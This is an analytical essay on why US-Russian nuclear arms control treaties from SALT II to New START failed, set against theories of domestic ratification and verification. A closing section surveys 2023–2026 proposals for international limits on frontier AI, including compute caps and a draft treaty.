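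### From a pandemic pause to suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. From mid-2021 they discussed how to resume inspections but could not agree. The United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Within a day Russia exempted all its facilities under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It complained that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States.

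The treaty's commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo at the end of November, in its first session for a year. Russia called off the session shortly before it opened and would not set another date. Russian officials attributed the decision to the "political level", according to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023).

On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused inspections and had not rescheduled the Cairo session within the 45 days allowed. The department expressed concern about Russia's warhead numbers but did not accuse it of exceeding the limit of 1,550. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

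Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. Before Russia would resume, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted France and Britain to join arms control talks. Russia sent formal notice a week later and stopped providing data and notifications under the treaty. It promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

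The United States responded in March by withholding its own twice-yearly data. In May it published its totals anyway, and on 1 June it stopped notifying Russia about the status and movement of its missiles and launchers. It called these measures reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they failed to do so. The commission never met again, because Russia rejected an American proposal for an emergency session in March 2023 and convened none afterwards.

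### Russia's legal case

Russia defended the suspension on two grounds from general treaty law, a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances.

Russia's charge of breach mainly concerned weapons that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted under the treaty. These were 56 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). Russia argued that the United States had not converted them in a way that Russia could confirm. The American total was exactly 800, and would have been 897 if none of these conversions had been valid. The State Department replied that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers and that Russian inspectors could examine them. It also denied that sanctions had kept the inspectors away, saying that they had visas and could come on their own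 aircraft or on commercial flights.

Russia's complaint about the submarines had some substance, because the United States could reverse the conversions. The 56 launchers were four tubes on each of 14 submarines, and in July 2025 Congress voted $62 million to reopen them once the treaty expired. But Russia had been making this complaint for years. It still accepted and conducted inspections until the pandemic and agreed to the 2021 extension, so the complaint does not explain why it acted in 2022 and 2023.

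To show a change of circumstances, Russia cited American support for Ukraine and what it called an attempt to inflict "strategic defeat" on Russia. It argued that these contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble, without which it would not have signed. Parsie (2024) reports in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* that Gottemoeller and her former colleague Marshall Brown answered that aid to Ukraine neither removed the basis for New START's obligations nor transformed their extent. Their argument was stronger, because the Vienna Convention requires a change that radically transforms a party's remaining obligations, and Russia's were the same as before the war. Russia also could not easily rely on circumstances that its own invasion had created.

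Russia also had a more understandable, practical objection. Ukraine had tried to strike some of the bases that the treaty opened to American inspectors, and Russia believed that the United States was helping Ukraine with intelligence. Russia called the American requests to inspect those bases "openly cynical". A government at war might well want to keep such inspectors out, but this was at most a reason to exempt particular bases for a time. It did not explain why Russia also refused to send data or to meet in the commission.

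### Counting warheads without inspectors

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, judged that after 2023 the United States could probably still monitor two of the three limits, those of 700 and 800, with satellites and other national technical means. The warhead limit was much harder to check by satellite.

In its January 2025 report, the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit for most of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

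Russia could have slightly exceeded the limit without intending to. In its last declaration it was one warhead below the limit, and its total rose and fell as missiles went into storage and submarines entered or left long repairs. One submarine returning to service could add dozens of warheads to the total. While the treaty was working, notifications let the United States follow such changes. Without them, it could not tell a scheduling problem from the start of a build-up, and Russia declined to discuss the matter when American officials raised it in December 2024.

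Some critics thought the department was too trusting. Parsie cites Matthew Costlow, who argued that Russia had been near the limit in 2022 and had since deployed more missiles able to carry several warheads, so American intelligence could have missed a breach. It could have missed a small one, but a large breach would have required work at many bases over many months, and the department had high confidence that this had not happened.

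### The last months of the treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after expiry, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January, according to NTI, he told the New York Times that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would make a better agreement. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 20 January that American and Russian diplomats had still not held talks about the proposal, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 4 February the Russian foreign ministry complained that the United States had deliberately left Russia's ideas unanswered.

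That night Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner discussed New START with Russian officials during talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* reported the next day that the two sides were close to a deal to observe the limits for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she knew of no such deal. Trump posted that New START was badly negotiated and "being grossly violated", and that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The treaty expired the same day, 5 February.

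On 6 February the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an "understanding" that both sides would act responsibly and that talks should start soon. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, the US Assistant Secretary of State for arms control, was asked about a gentlemen's agreement. He replied "I know of no such agreement" and added that the matter was still in the president's hands, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

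These accounts are compatible if, as seems most likely, the envoys reached an oral understanding that Trump neither endorsed nor publicly rejected. Axios's sources had warned that both presidents still needed to approve the plan, and nothing suggests that Trump did. The State Department's arms control officials had taken no active part in the talks, so Yeaw could have been unaware of any agreement. Peskov confirmed only a promise of responsible behaviour, which is vaguer than a commitment to observe fixed limits for six months.

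Observers also disagree about whether Trump rejected Putin's offer. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that he did, in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026). Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says that Washington never formally answered, and that Russia found this more offensive than a refusal. In his post of 5 February, Trump rejected an extension of the treaty, which the treaty's text no longer allowed, but did not mention Putin's actual proposal, an informal promise by each side to stay within the old limits. Trump therefore gave no formal answer to the proposal, but the effect was the same as a refusal.

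### Russia's conditional restraint

Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. This was a one-sided version of the arrangement that had preserved SALT II's limits in the early 1980s, when both governments publicly pledged to observe them.

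The Trump administration said it wanted a broader agreement. In Geneva on 6 February, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that he wanted future arms control to cover every Russian nuclear weapon, including new types outside New START, and to address China's build-up. He also pointed out that the United States had stored warheads it could deploy if the president decided to.

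China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied the same day that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He argued that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first, and urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer. China had little to gain from talks. Its arsenal was far smaller, and the United States was asking it to accept limits without saying what it would get in return. FAS suggests that the United States might offer to give up parts of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system.

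Hardly anything happened for the next nine months. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 20 October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings of officials at multilateral events, according to RIA Novosti (2026). Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that in November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization were still expressing regret that Putin's proposal had come to nothing.

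### Have the forces grown?

Both countries could add warheads much faster than they could build missiles. FAS estimates that the quickest American option would be to load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, some of them within days or weeks. The United States could realistically add another 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine missiles over many months. Its land-based missiles could go from 400 warheads to at most 800, but the full increase would take several years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds more to its bombers. If both sides loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed forces would nearly double.

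By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the United States or Russia had begun a large build-up. Money to reopen the closed tubes on US submarines had been available since March, but in October Andrea Howard, a US Navy officer, still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine, the same number as under the treaty (Howard 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). Russia's declared policy had not changed either.

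This evidence is thin, however. Lewis estimates that both countries remain below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but he has to rely on the last totals they exchanged, 659 and 540 in September 2022. Either could have added some warheads to existing missiles without outside analysts noticing. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that as intelligence estimates become less precise, commanders will probably ask for more weapons to be safe.

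### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints their joint statement in full. Two of its sentences concern nuclear weapons. In the first, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the second, they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The rest concerns the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, and does not mention AI.

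The three leaders set no limits or timetable. Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball calls it "woefully insufficient" and points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, said more in January 2022, when they also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Those five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions.

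More promisingly, Xi's remarks for the meeting omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, and China had abandoned its last nuclear talks with the United States, held in 2023, because of arms sales to Taiwan.

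Trump described the main obstacle on the flight home, when he said it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to offer to give up half. Lewis puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in 2023, Russia's at about 4,600 and China's at more than 600. An equal limit on warheads would therefore either require deep American and Russian cuts or allow China to expand its stockpile to several times its present size.

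Lewis suggests limiting missiles and bombers instead, because the three countries are much closer in these. He estimates that China has about 492 deployed, or 642 if it has filled all its silos. Each president could promise to stay at or below 700 as long as the others did, and satellites could verify this without inspections. No country would have to dismantle anything. Lewis acknowledges that the promise would not stop China from putting more warheads on its missiles, and China's growing number of warheads is what worries Washington most. It might still be worth having, since the limits the superpowers observed informally under SALT II were also close to what they already had.

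### Ukraine, verification and China as causes

The war in Ukraine best explains why the two governments had no successor treaty ready. The United States broke off the Strategic Stability Dialogue over the war, and Russia cited it when refusing inspections, cancelling the Cairo meeting and suspending the treaty. Both sides therefore linked arms control to the war at first, but by 2023 the American position had changed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss strategic weapons "irrespective of anything else going on in the world", and that June the White House proposed talks with Russia and China without preconditions, which both reportedly refused. Ryabkov objected to what he called compartmentalisation, in which the United States picked out the subjects it cared about and ignored those that mattered to Russia.

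Heather Williams, an American arms control specialist whom Bugos quotes, thought that Russia had probably tried to use New START as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. If so, it failed, much as the Duma had gained nothing by delaying START II. The United States valued inspections, but not enough to abandon Ukraine. Even without the war, the two sides might not have agreed on a new treaty by 2026, given how far apart they had been in 2021. But inspections would probably have resumed, and the negotiators would have had four more years to work.

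The war explains less about the final months. Putin's September 2025 offer to keep existing limits depended on American restraint. Russia had set aside its main condition of 2023, an end to American support for Ukraine, at least for a temporary arrangement. Trump could have accepted with a brief statement. The Senate had insisted in 2010 that further reductions be made by treaty, but a political promise to keep existing limits did not need its approval.

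The loss of verification made Putin's offer easier to ignore. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, cited Russia's non-compliance as one reason for calling the treaty "increasingly obsolete", and Trump made the same complaint. Some specialists saw no value in limits that the United States could not check. But the verification procedures had worked for nine years, and Russia refused them for political reasons, not because of a technical problem or an ambiguous weapon like the 9M729. American intelligence could also still detect a large violation, which mattered most during a one-year arrangement. The loss of verification may do more damage to a successor treaty. In February 2023 three Democratic committee chairmen, all supporters of arms control, warned that Russia's compliance with New START would be critical when the Senate considered another treaty. A new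 treaty would also need votes from many less sympathetic senators.

Concern about China best explains why the United States did not accept the offer. Axios reported that it was the main reason for the White House's scepticism, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the day before expiry that real arms control was impossible without China. Officials under Biden had already warned that the United States might need more deployed weapons if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favoured a modest increase because China's expansion was giving American planners more targets. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the expiry on an American wish to be free to deploy more warheads.

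Even so, China was a poor reason to turn down one year of restraint. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, and a one-year promise would not have stopped him from negotiating with Xi. As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, the United States stayed within the limits for the first ten months after expiry, although it had declined to promise that it would. It kept its freedom to build up but did not visibly use it, and it gave up a public Russian commitment that would have lasted until February 2027.

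## What the four cases and wider research show about causes

Each of the four cases has several possible causes for its failure, and a single case can rarely show which mattered most. Political scientists have looked for patterns across many more negotiations. They have developed general theories of domestic politics and of verification, and have long argued about whether arms control can succeed while political relations are bad.

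### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader who bargains at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home whose support the deal needs. He calls the set of agreements that the domestic side would accept its "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

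Suppose two countries are negotiating a ceiling on warheads. One country's legislature will accept any ceiling of 2,000 or more, and the other's will accept anything up to 2,500, so any number in between would work. If the first legislature raises its minimum to 2,400, its negotiator gets a better deal, because only 2,400 to 2,500 is left. If it raises the minimum to 2,600, no deal is possible. The US Senate's two-thirds rule similarly helps American negotiators hold out for more, but it also makes other governments doubt that the United States can ratify what it signs.

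Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise approved at home. START II is close to a pure case of involuntary defection, because Clinton wanted the 1997 missile-defence agreements but never had the votes for them.

Putnam's theory fits SALT II less well. He treats the SALT talks as an issue on which domestic critics all want a tougher deal, but Carter also faced critics on the left, such as George McGovern, who wanted deeper cuts.

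### The price of ratification

Putnam's basic model assumes that negotiators have no policy preferences of their own. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, ask what happens when senators think the president is a dove. In their model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether the other country can be trusted to comply, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A hawkish president would not agree to unsafe cuts, so that senator can take the president's signature as a sign that the cuts are safe. A dovish president might want the cuts even if the other country were going to cheat.

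The dove therefore needs an endorsement from a specialist whom other senators trust, and the specialist can ask for something in return, usually more defence spending. In the model, an endorsement obtained this way still reassures the deciding senator, because the specialist would demand much more for supporting a dangerous treaty than for supporting a safe one.

Kreps and colleagues test this on two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon got SALT I's limits on missiles through the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He promised to give the military a new submarine and bomber, which Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter had to go further to try to win over Sam Nunn. In December 1979 he raised his planned growth in defence spending from 3 percent to about 4 percent, but Nunn was still not fully satisfied.

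The other pair is the Moscow Treaty and New START. George W. Bush won unanimous Senate approval for the Moscow Treaty. To win support for New START, Obama offered $80 billion for nuclear modernisation, then added about $4 billion after Republicans made gains in the November 2010 elections. His officials had at least thirty exchanges with Jon Kyl before Kyl withdrew his support. They then won the endorsement of another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee.

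Neither pair of treaties isolates the effect of having a dove as president. Congress had demanded equal numbers after SALT I, which made SALT II harder to negotiate. Russia had invaded Georgia between the Moscow Treaty and New START, and New START included a new inspection system that senators could criticise. Partisanship and hawkishness are also interchangeable in the model, because a senator who distrusts Obama's judgement and one who wants to deny him a victory would vote the same way. The cases are good evidence that Democratic presidents have had to offer more to win Senate support, but weaker evidence that perceived dovishness is the reason.

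The wider record supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen arms control agreements since 1945. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed, with never more than six votes against, and four of the six that Democrats signed. Even if the two failures had fallen at random among the fifteen, there would have been a one-in-seven chance that Democrats had signed both. Treaties signed by Republicans could also wait years for a vote. Two that limited underground nuclear explosions, signed in 1974 and 1976, did not get one until 1990.

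The advantage of hawks may also depend on whether leaders face voters. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that a dove does better in an autocracy, because he wants a deal and has no electorate to reassure. That would explain why Reagan and Gorbachev made such an effective pair. It also loosely fits START II. Yeltsin was conciliatory but faced voters and a hostile parliament, and the treaty passed under Putin, who was tougher but also had a friendlier Duma.

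### Why inspections can be too revealing

Two rivals that stop arming at the same time could keep the same balance of power and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom do this because inspectors who check compliance also learn things that would help in a war. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity, they argue, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

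Their model has one country, A, that watches and another, B, that might secretly arm. In each period A can attack, start its own build-up, or offer B a settlement. B chooses whether to admit monitors and then whether to invest in a weapon. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. B will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

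Here S is what the two countries save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is B's gain if the weapon works, and δ is a discount for the future. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

As an invented example, suppose S is 20, G is 50, *k* is 1, λ is 0.2, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Cheating is worth 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9, and the expected loss from it is 4 + 16τ, so A needs at least a 31 percent chance of detecting it. If satellites give A a 40 percent chance, the two can make a deal without inspections. If satellites give only 10 percent, a deal requires B to let inspectors in. But suppose any inspections that would catch cheating more than 25 percent of the time would also show A how to win a war with few losses. Inspections that are safe for B are then too weak for A, and no deal is possible even though both would gain from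 one.

If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. A would see cheating as soon as it began and would be no worse off than without an agreement. The difficulty of reaching a deal therefore depends on what else is near the weapons. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large and few. Turning that material into warheads is a small operation that a country could hide on almost any military base, so verifying a ban on it would expose far more secrets than verifying a ban on making the material.

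Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how little was in British arsenals, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq blocked inspectors from the office that concealed its weapons programmes because it also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA was reportedly using inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but its obstruction convinced Washington that it was hiding them.

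The INF Treaty has been cited as a deal that became possible when negotiators reduced the risk of inspections revealing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a Soviet plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

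These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but that figure is not an estimate of how much arming the problem caused. The danger is also hard to measure. During the INF talks, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Officials who dislike inspections for other reasons can always say they are protecting secrets, though a new leader may stop believing them.

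Coe and Vaynman overstate the point when they argue that domestic opposition to arms control arises only because this trade-off usually rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy hawks. Their explanation fits John Glenn's doubts about SALT II well, but Nunn wanted a larger defence budget. The Duma objected to START II over cost and missile defence, and inspections had almost nothing to do with that treaty's failure.

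Their theory is more useful for New START, if one adds that the danger from inspections can grow after a treaty takes effect. Once Ukraine was attacking some of Russia's bases, inspections that Russia had accepted for years could have done it much more harm. The model leaves this out because it keeps the military value of the information constant. A related problem affected the INF dispute. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, find that a government that publishes its evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next violation. This risk was one reason the United States told Russia so little about how it had tracked the 9M729.

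### Do treaties follow political relations?

Some specialists think arguments about votes and inspections miss the main cause. Colin Gray's *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) is the best-known statement of this view, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, still defends it. Its proponents argue that hostile governments will not give up weapons they need for their political aims, and that Washington lets violations pass to keep the process going. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more mildly that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal.

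Rivals have often made or kept arms control agreements while relations were bad. This weakens the case for linkage, or demanding better behaviour from a rival before signing, which makes some sense if treaties depend on good relations. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972 while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Both superpowers kept to SALT II's limits for years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States and Russia met New START's limits in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

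Rivals can sign the same treaty because they share an interest or because each expects a different benefit. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, and that both feared these challenges could lead to war. John Maurer adds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage in the same negotiation.

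START II is the strongest evidence that good relations are not enough to bring a treaty into force. Bush and Yeltsin signed it in January 1993, when relations were better than at any point in the Cold War, but it never took effect.

The evidence better supports Gray's narrower claim, that rivals will not give up what they need. Most limits that survived bad relations were close to what each side already had. Russia came to want a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it cheated. But Gorbachev had given up the modern SS-20 under the same treaty, so what a government thinks it needs can change with its leader.

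Making a treaty conditional could also mean losing its limits, a risk that supporters of linkage tend to underrate. According to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, Victoria Nuland had called for a shorter extension of New START that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith. Biden instead extended the treaty for five years without conditions. A two-year extension would have run out in February 2023, the month Putin suspended the treaty, and the numerical limits would probably have lapsed too.

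### Conditions, triggers and stated reasons

Governments usually explain a treaty's end by pointing to a recent event. That event may have determined whether the treaty ended, or only when. The table lists the event, the longer-term condition and the governments' stated reasons separately.

| Treaty | Underlying condition | Trigger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Too few votes in the Senate and growing distrust of the Soviet Union | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | The invasion (Carter) |
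| START II | The Duma required missile-defence agreements that the Senate would not approve | US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, June 2002 | The withdrawal and incomplete US ratification (Russia) |
| INF Treaty | Other countries, above all China, had missiles that the treaty denied to both parties | Russia's 9M729 missile | Russia's breach (United States) |
| New START | The war in Ukraine and American concern about China | The expiry date, 5 February 2026 | Poor terms and Russian violations (United States); no American reply to Putin's offer (Russia) |

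Participants disagreed about why SALT II went unratified. Platt describes one camp that blamed the treaty's terms and another that blamed Soviet behaviour. Zbigniew Brzezinski said SALT was "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region where Soviet and Cuban forces had helped Ethiopia fight Somalia. That dates the damage to nearly two years before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and polls partly support him. In July 1978, more Americans wanted military equality with the Soviet Union than superiority. By October 1979, 49 percent wanted superiority and 43 percent equality.

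Kreps and colleagues are more optimistic about Carter's chances, quoting Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in the second half of August 1979. A vote then might have succeeded, but the Senate could hardly have held one so soon, since it took more than five months to approve the far more popular INF Treaty. At that pace it would have voted on SALT II in early December, after the Cuban brigade affair and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. So without the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter could have won the vote, but his chances would probably have been less than even.

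**START II.** Keeping the ABM Treaty in 2002 would not have freed START II, which the Duma's condition had already blocked for two years.

**INF Treaty.** The trigger mattered more here than in the other three cases. Without Russia's 9M729 missile, the treaty would probably have survived 2019. But Russia built the missile because it already wanted to escape the ban, so the trigger was not an outside event like the invasion of Afghanistan. Anderson and Nelson trace Russia's reasons to changes since 1987. When the superpowers signed the treaty, only about eight countries could produce, mostly on their own, missiles with a range above 300 kilometres. The United States had also deployed its own missiles mainly to reassure allies. A Pentagon official from that period recalled never hearing of a target more specific than Soviet territory. Both parties found the ban easier to accept in 1987 than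 their successors did thirty years later.

**New START** ended on a fixed expiry date, which required no decision from either president. Its lapse therefore doesn't show whether they would have extended the treaty if its text had allowed it. Putin probably would have. Trump did not accept an informal one-year offer that committed him to less than an extension would have, which suggests that he would not have extended the treaty.

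The triggers therefore explain when these treaties failed better than why they failed, except in the INF case. Domestic politics explains most of SALT II's failure and much of START II's, as legislators in both countries used START II to fight over missile defence. The INF Treaty is the only one of the four in which a dispute over compliance was central, and even there the parties had other reasons for wanting to leave. New START failed mainly because both governments tied it to other conflicts.

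### Two Senate votes

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The vote is weak evidence for any one explanation of why treaties succeed, because every explanation predicts it. Reagan was a hawk, the treaty had strict inspections, the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and relations were improving.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, is a better test. Clinton signed it in 1996, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, eighteen short of the required two thirds. Observers considered the rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency (Bower 2008). Every Democrat who voted supported the treaty, but only 7 percent of Republicans did.

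In January 1996, also with Clinton in office and a Republican majority in the Senate, 91 percent of Republican senators had voted for START II, so the president in office cannot explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a Republican had signed START II, as Kreps and colleagues would expect. Another is that START II would have removed the Soviet-built missiles that American planners feared most, while a permanent test ban would have restricted the United States as well, and opponents argued that small explosions might escape detection. Both probably mattered, but two votes are too few to tell how much each contributed.

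### What the sample leaves out

Four treaties are too few to show how much each cause mattered, and they are not independent. The end of the ABM Treaty affected START II, and Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty damaged American confidence in New START. The same two countries negotiated all four, so some of the patterns may come from the US Constitution or from Russian politics. Unlike a two-party treaty, a treaty with many members might survive one country's departure.

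The four cases were also chosen because they failed, which makes it easy to mistake a common condition for a cause. For example, the Duma linked the Moscow Treaty to a war, delaying it in protest as it had delayed START II, but the Moscow Treaty still took effect. If linkage appears in treaties that succeed as well as in those that fail, it cannot explain the failures by itself. The explanation also depends on who took up the linkage and how much support the treaty had without it.

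Agreements that were never signed are harder to study and may matter more. Putnam points out that negotiators who expect a defeat at home often give up before there is a treaty to vote on. If they could predict the vote perfectly, the Senate would never reject a treaty. Rejections therefore reflect presidents' misjudgments of the vote, and counting them understates how often domestic opposition prevents agreements. Kreps and colleagues add that growing partisanship gives Democratic presidents a reason to avoid the Senate by using executive agreements, which a list of treaties would omit.

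Coe and Vaynman deal with this problem better than most, because they include failures to agree. They compare the unsuccessful 1964 talks on a missile freeze with SALT I, which succeeded after satellites had improved. But they too chose their cases, and they judge the danger of inspections largely from statements by officials who were arguing for or against them. Their evidence is stronger on why governments cannot agree on limits than on why a treaty that both sides have signed later fails, as happened in all four of these cases.

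## Proposals and talks on limiting frontier AI, 2023–2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how capable AI models may become, how much computing power developers may use to train them, or how quickly companies may release them. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it draws on product safety rules (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*) and sets no ceiling on development. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would set one. Company leaders have called for slower development, and the United States and China have begun official talks on AI's risks.

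### What an agreement could limit

A limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest kind to express as a number. A legal limit on the training compute of any one model is called a compute cap. Before starting a training run, developers know roughly how much compute it will need, and the largest runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do, and better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

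Governments could also control who may buy advanced chips and what the owners may do with them. The idea comes from nuclear non-proliferation, which restricts the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory.

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, for example by forbidding models that can do AI research without human help. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might find out only afterwards that it had broken the rule. Developers also disagree about how to measure capability.

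The last option is pacing, which means slowing or staging AI development so that safeguards can keep up. An agreement might require a waiting period between one model and the next, or before each release. If it covered only releases, a company could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

The early proposals borrowed from nuclear history. In 2023 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

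### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) with anything like current methods. Their treaty would stop work towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify this. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition through an executive council, which other powerful states might join later.

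| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted, if the methods are allowed |
| Holding chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The cap is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. The parties could change it later.

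Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, though a training run might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The chip rule would do little to stop a small secret training run, but it would make a prohibited run very slow for anyone with a single hidden cluster. Someone with many hidden chips could train much faster, so the draft also requires governments to find the chips that companies and states already own.

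They would do this with sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check what the owners were using them for. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

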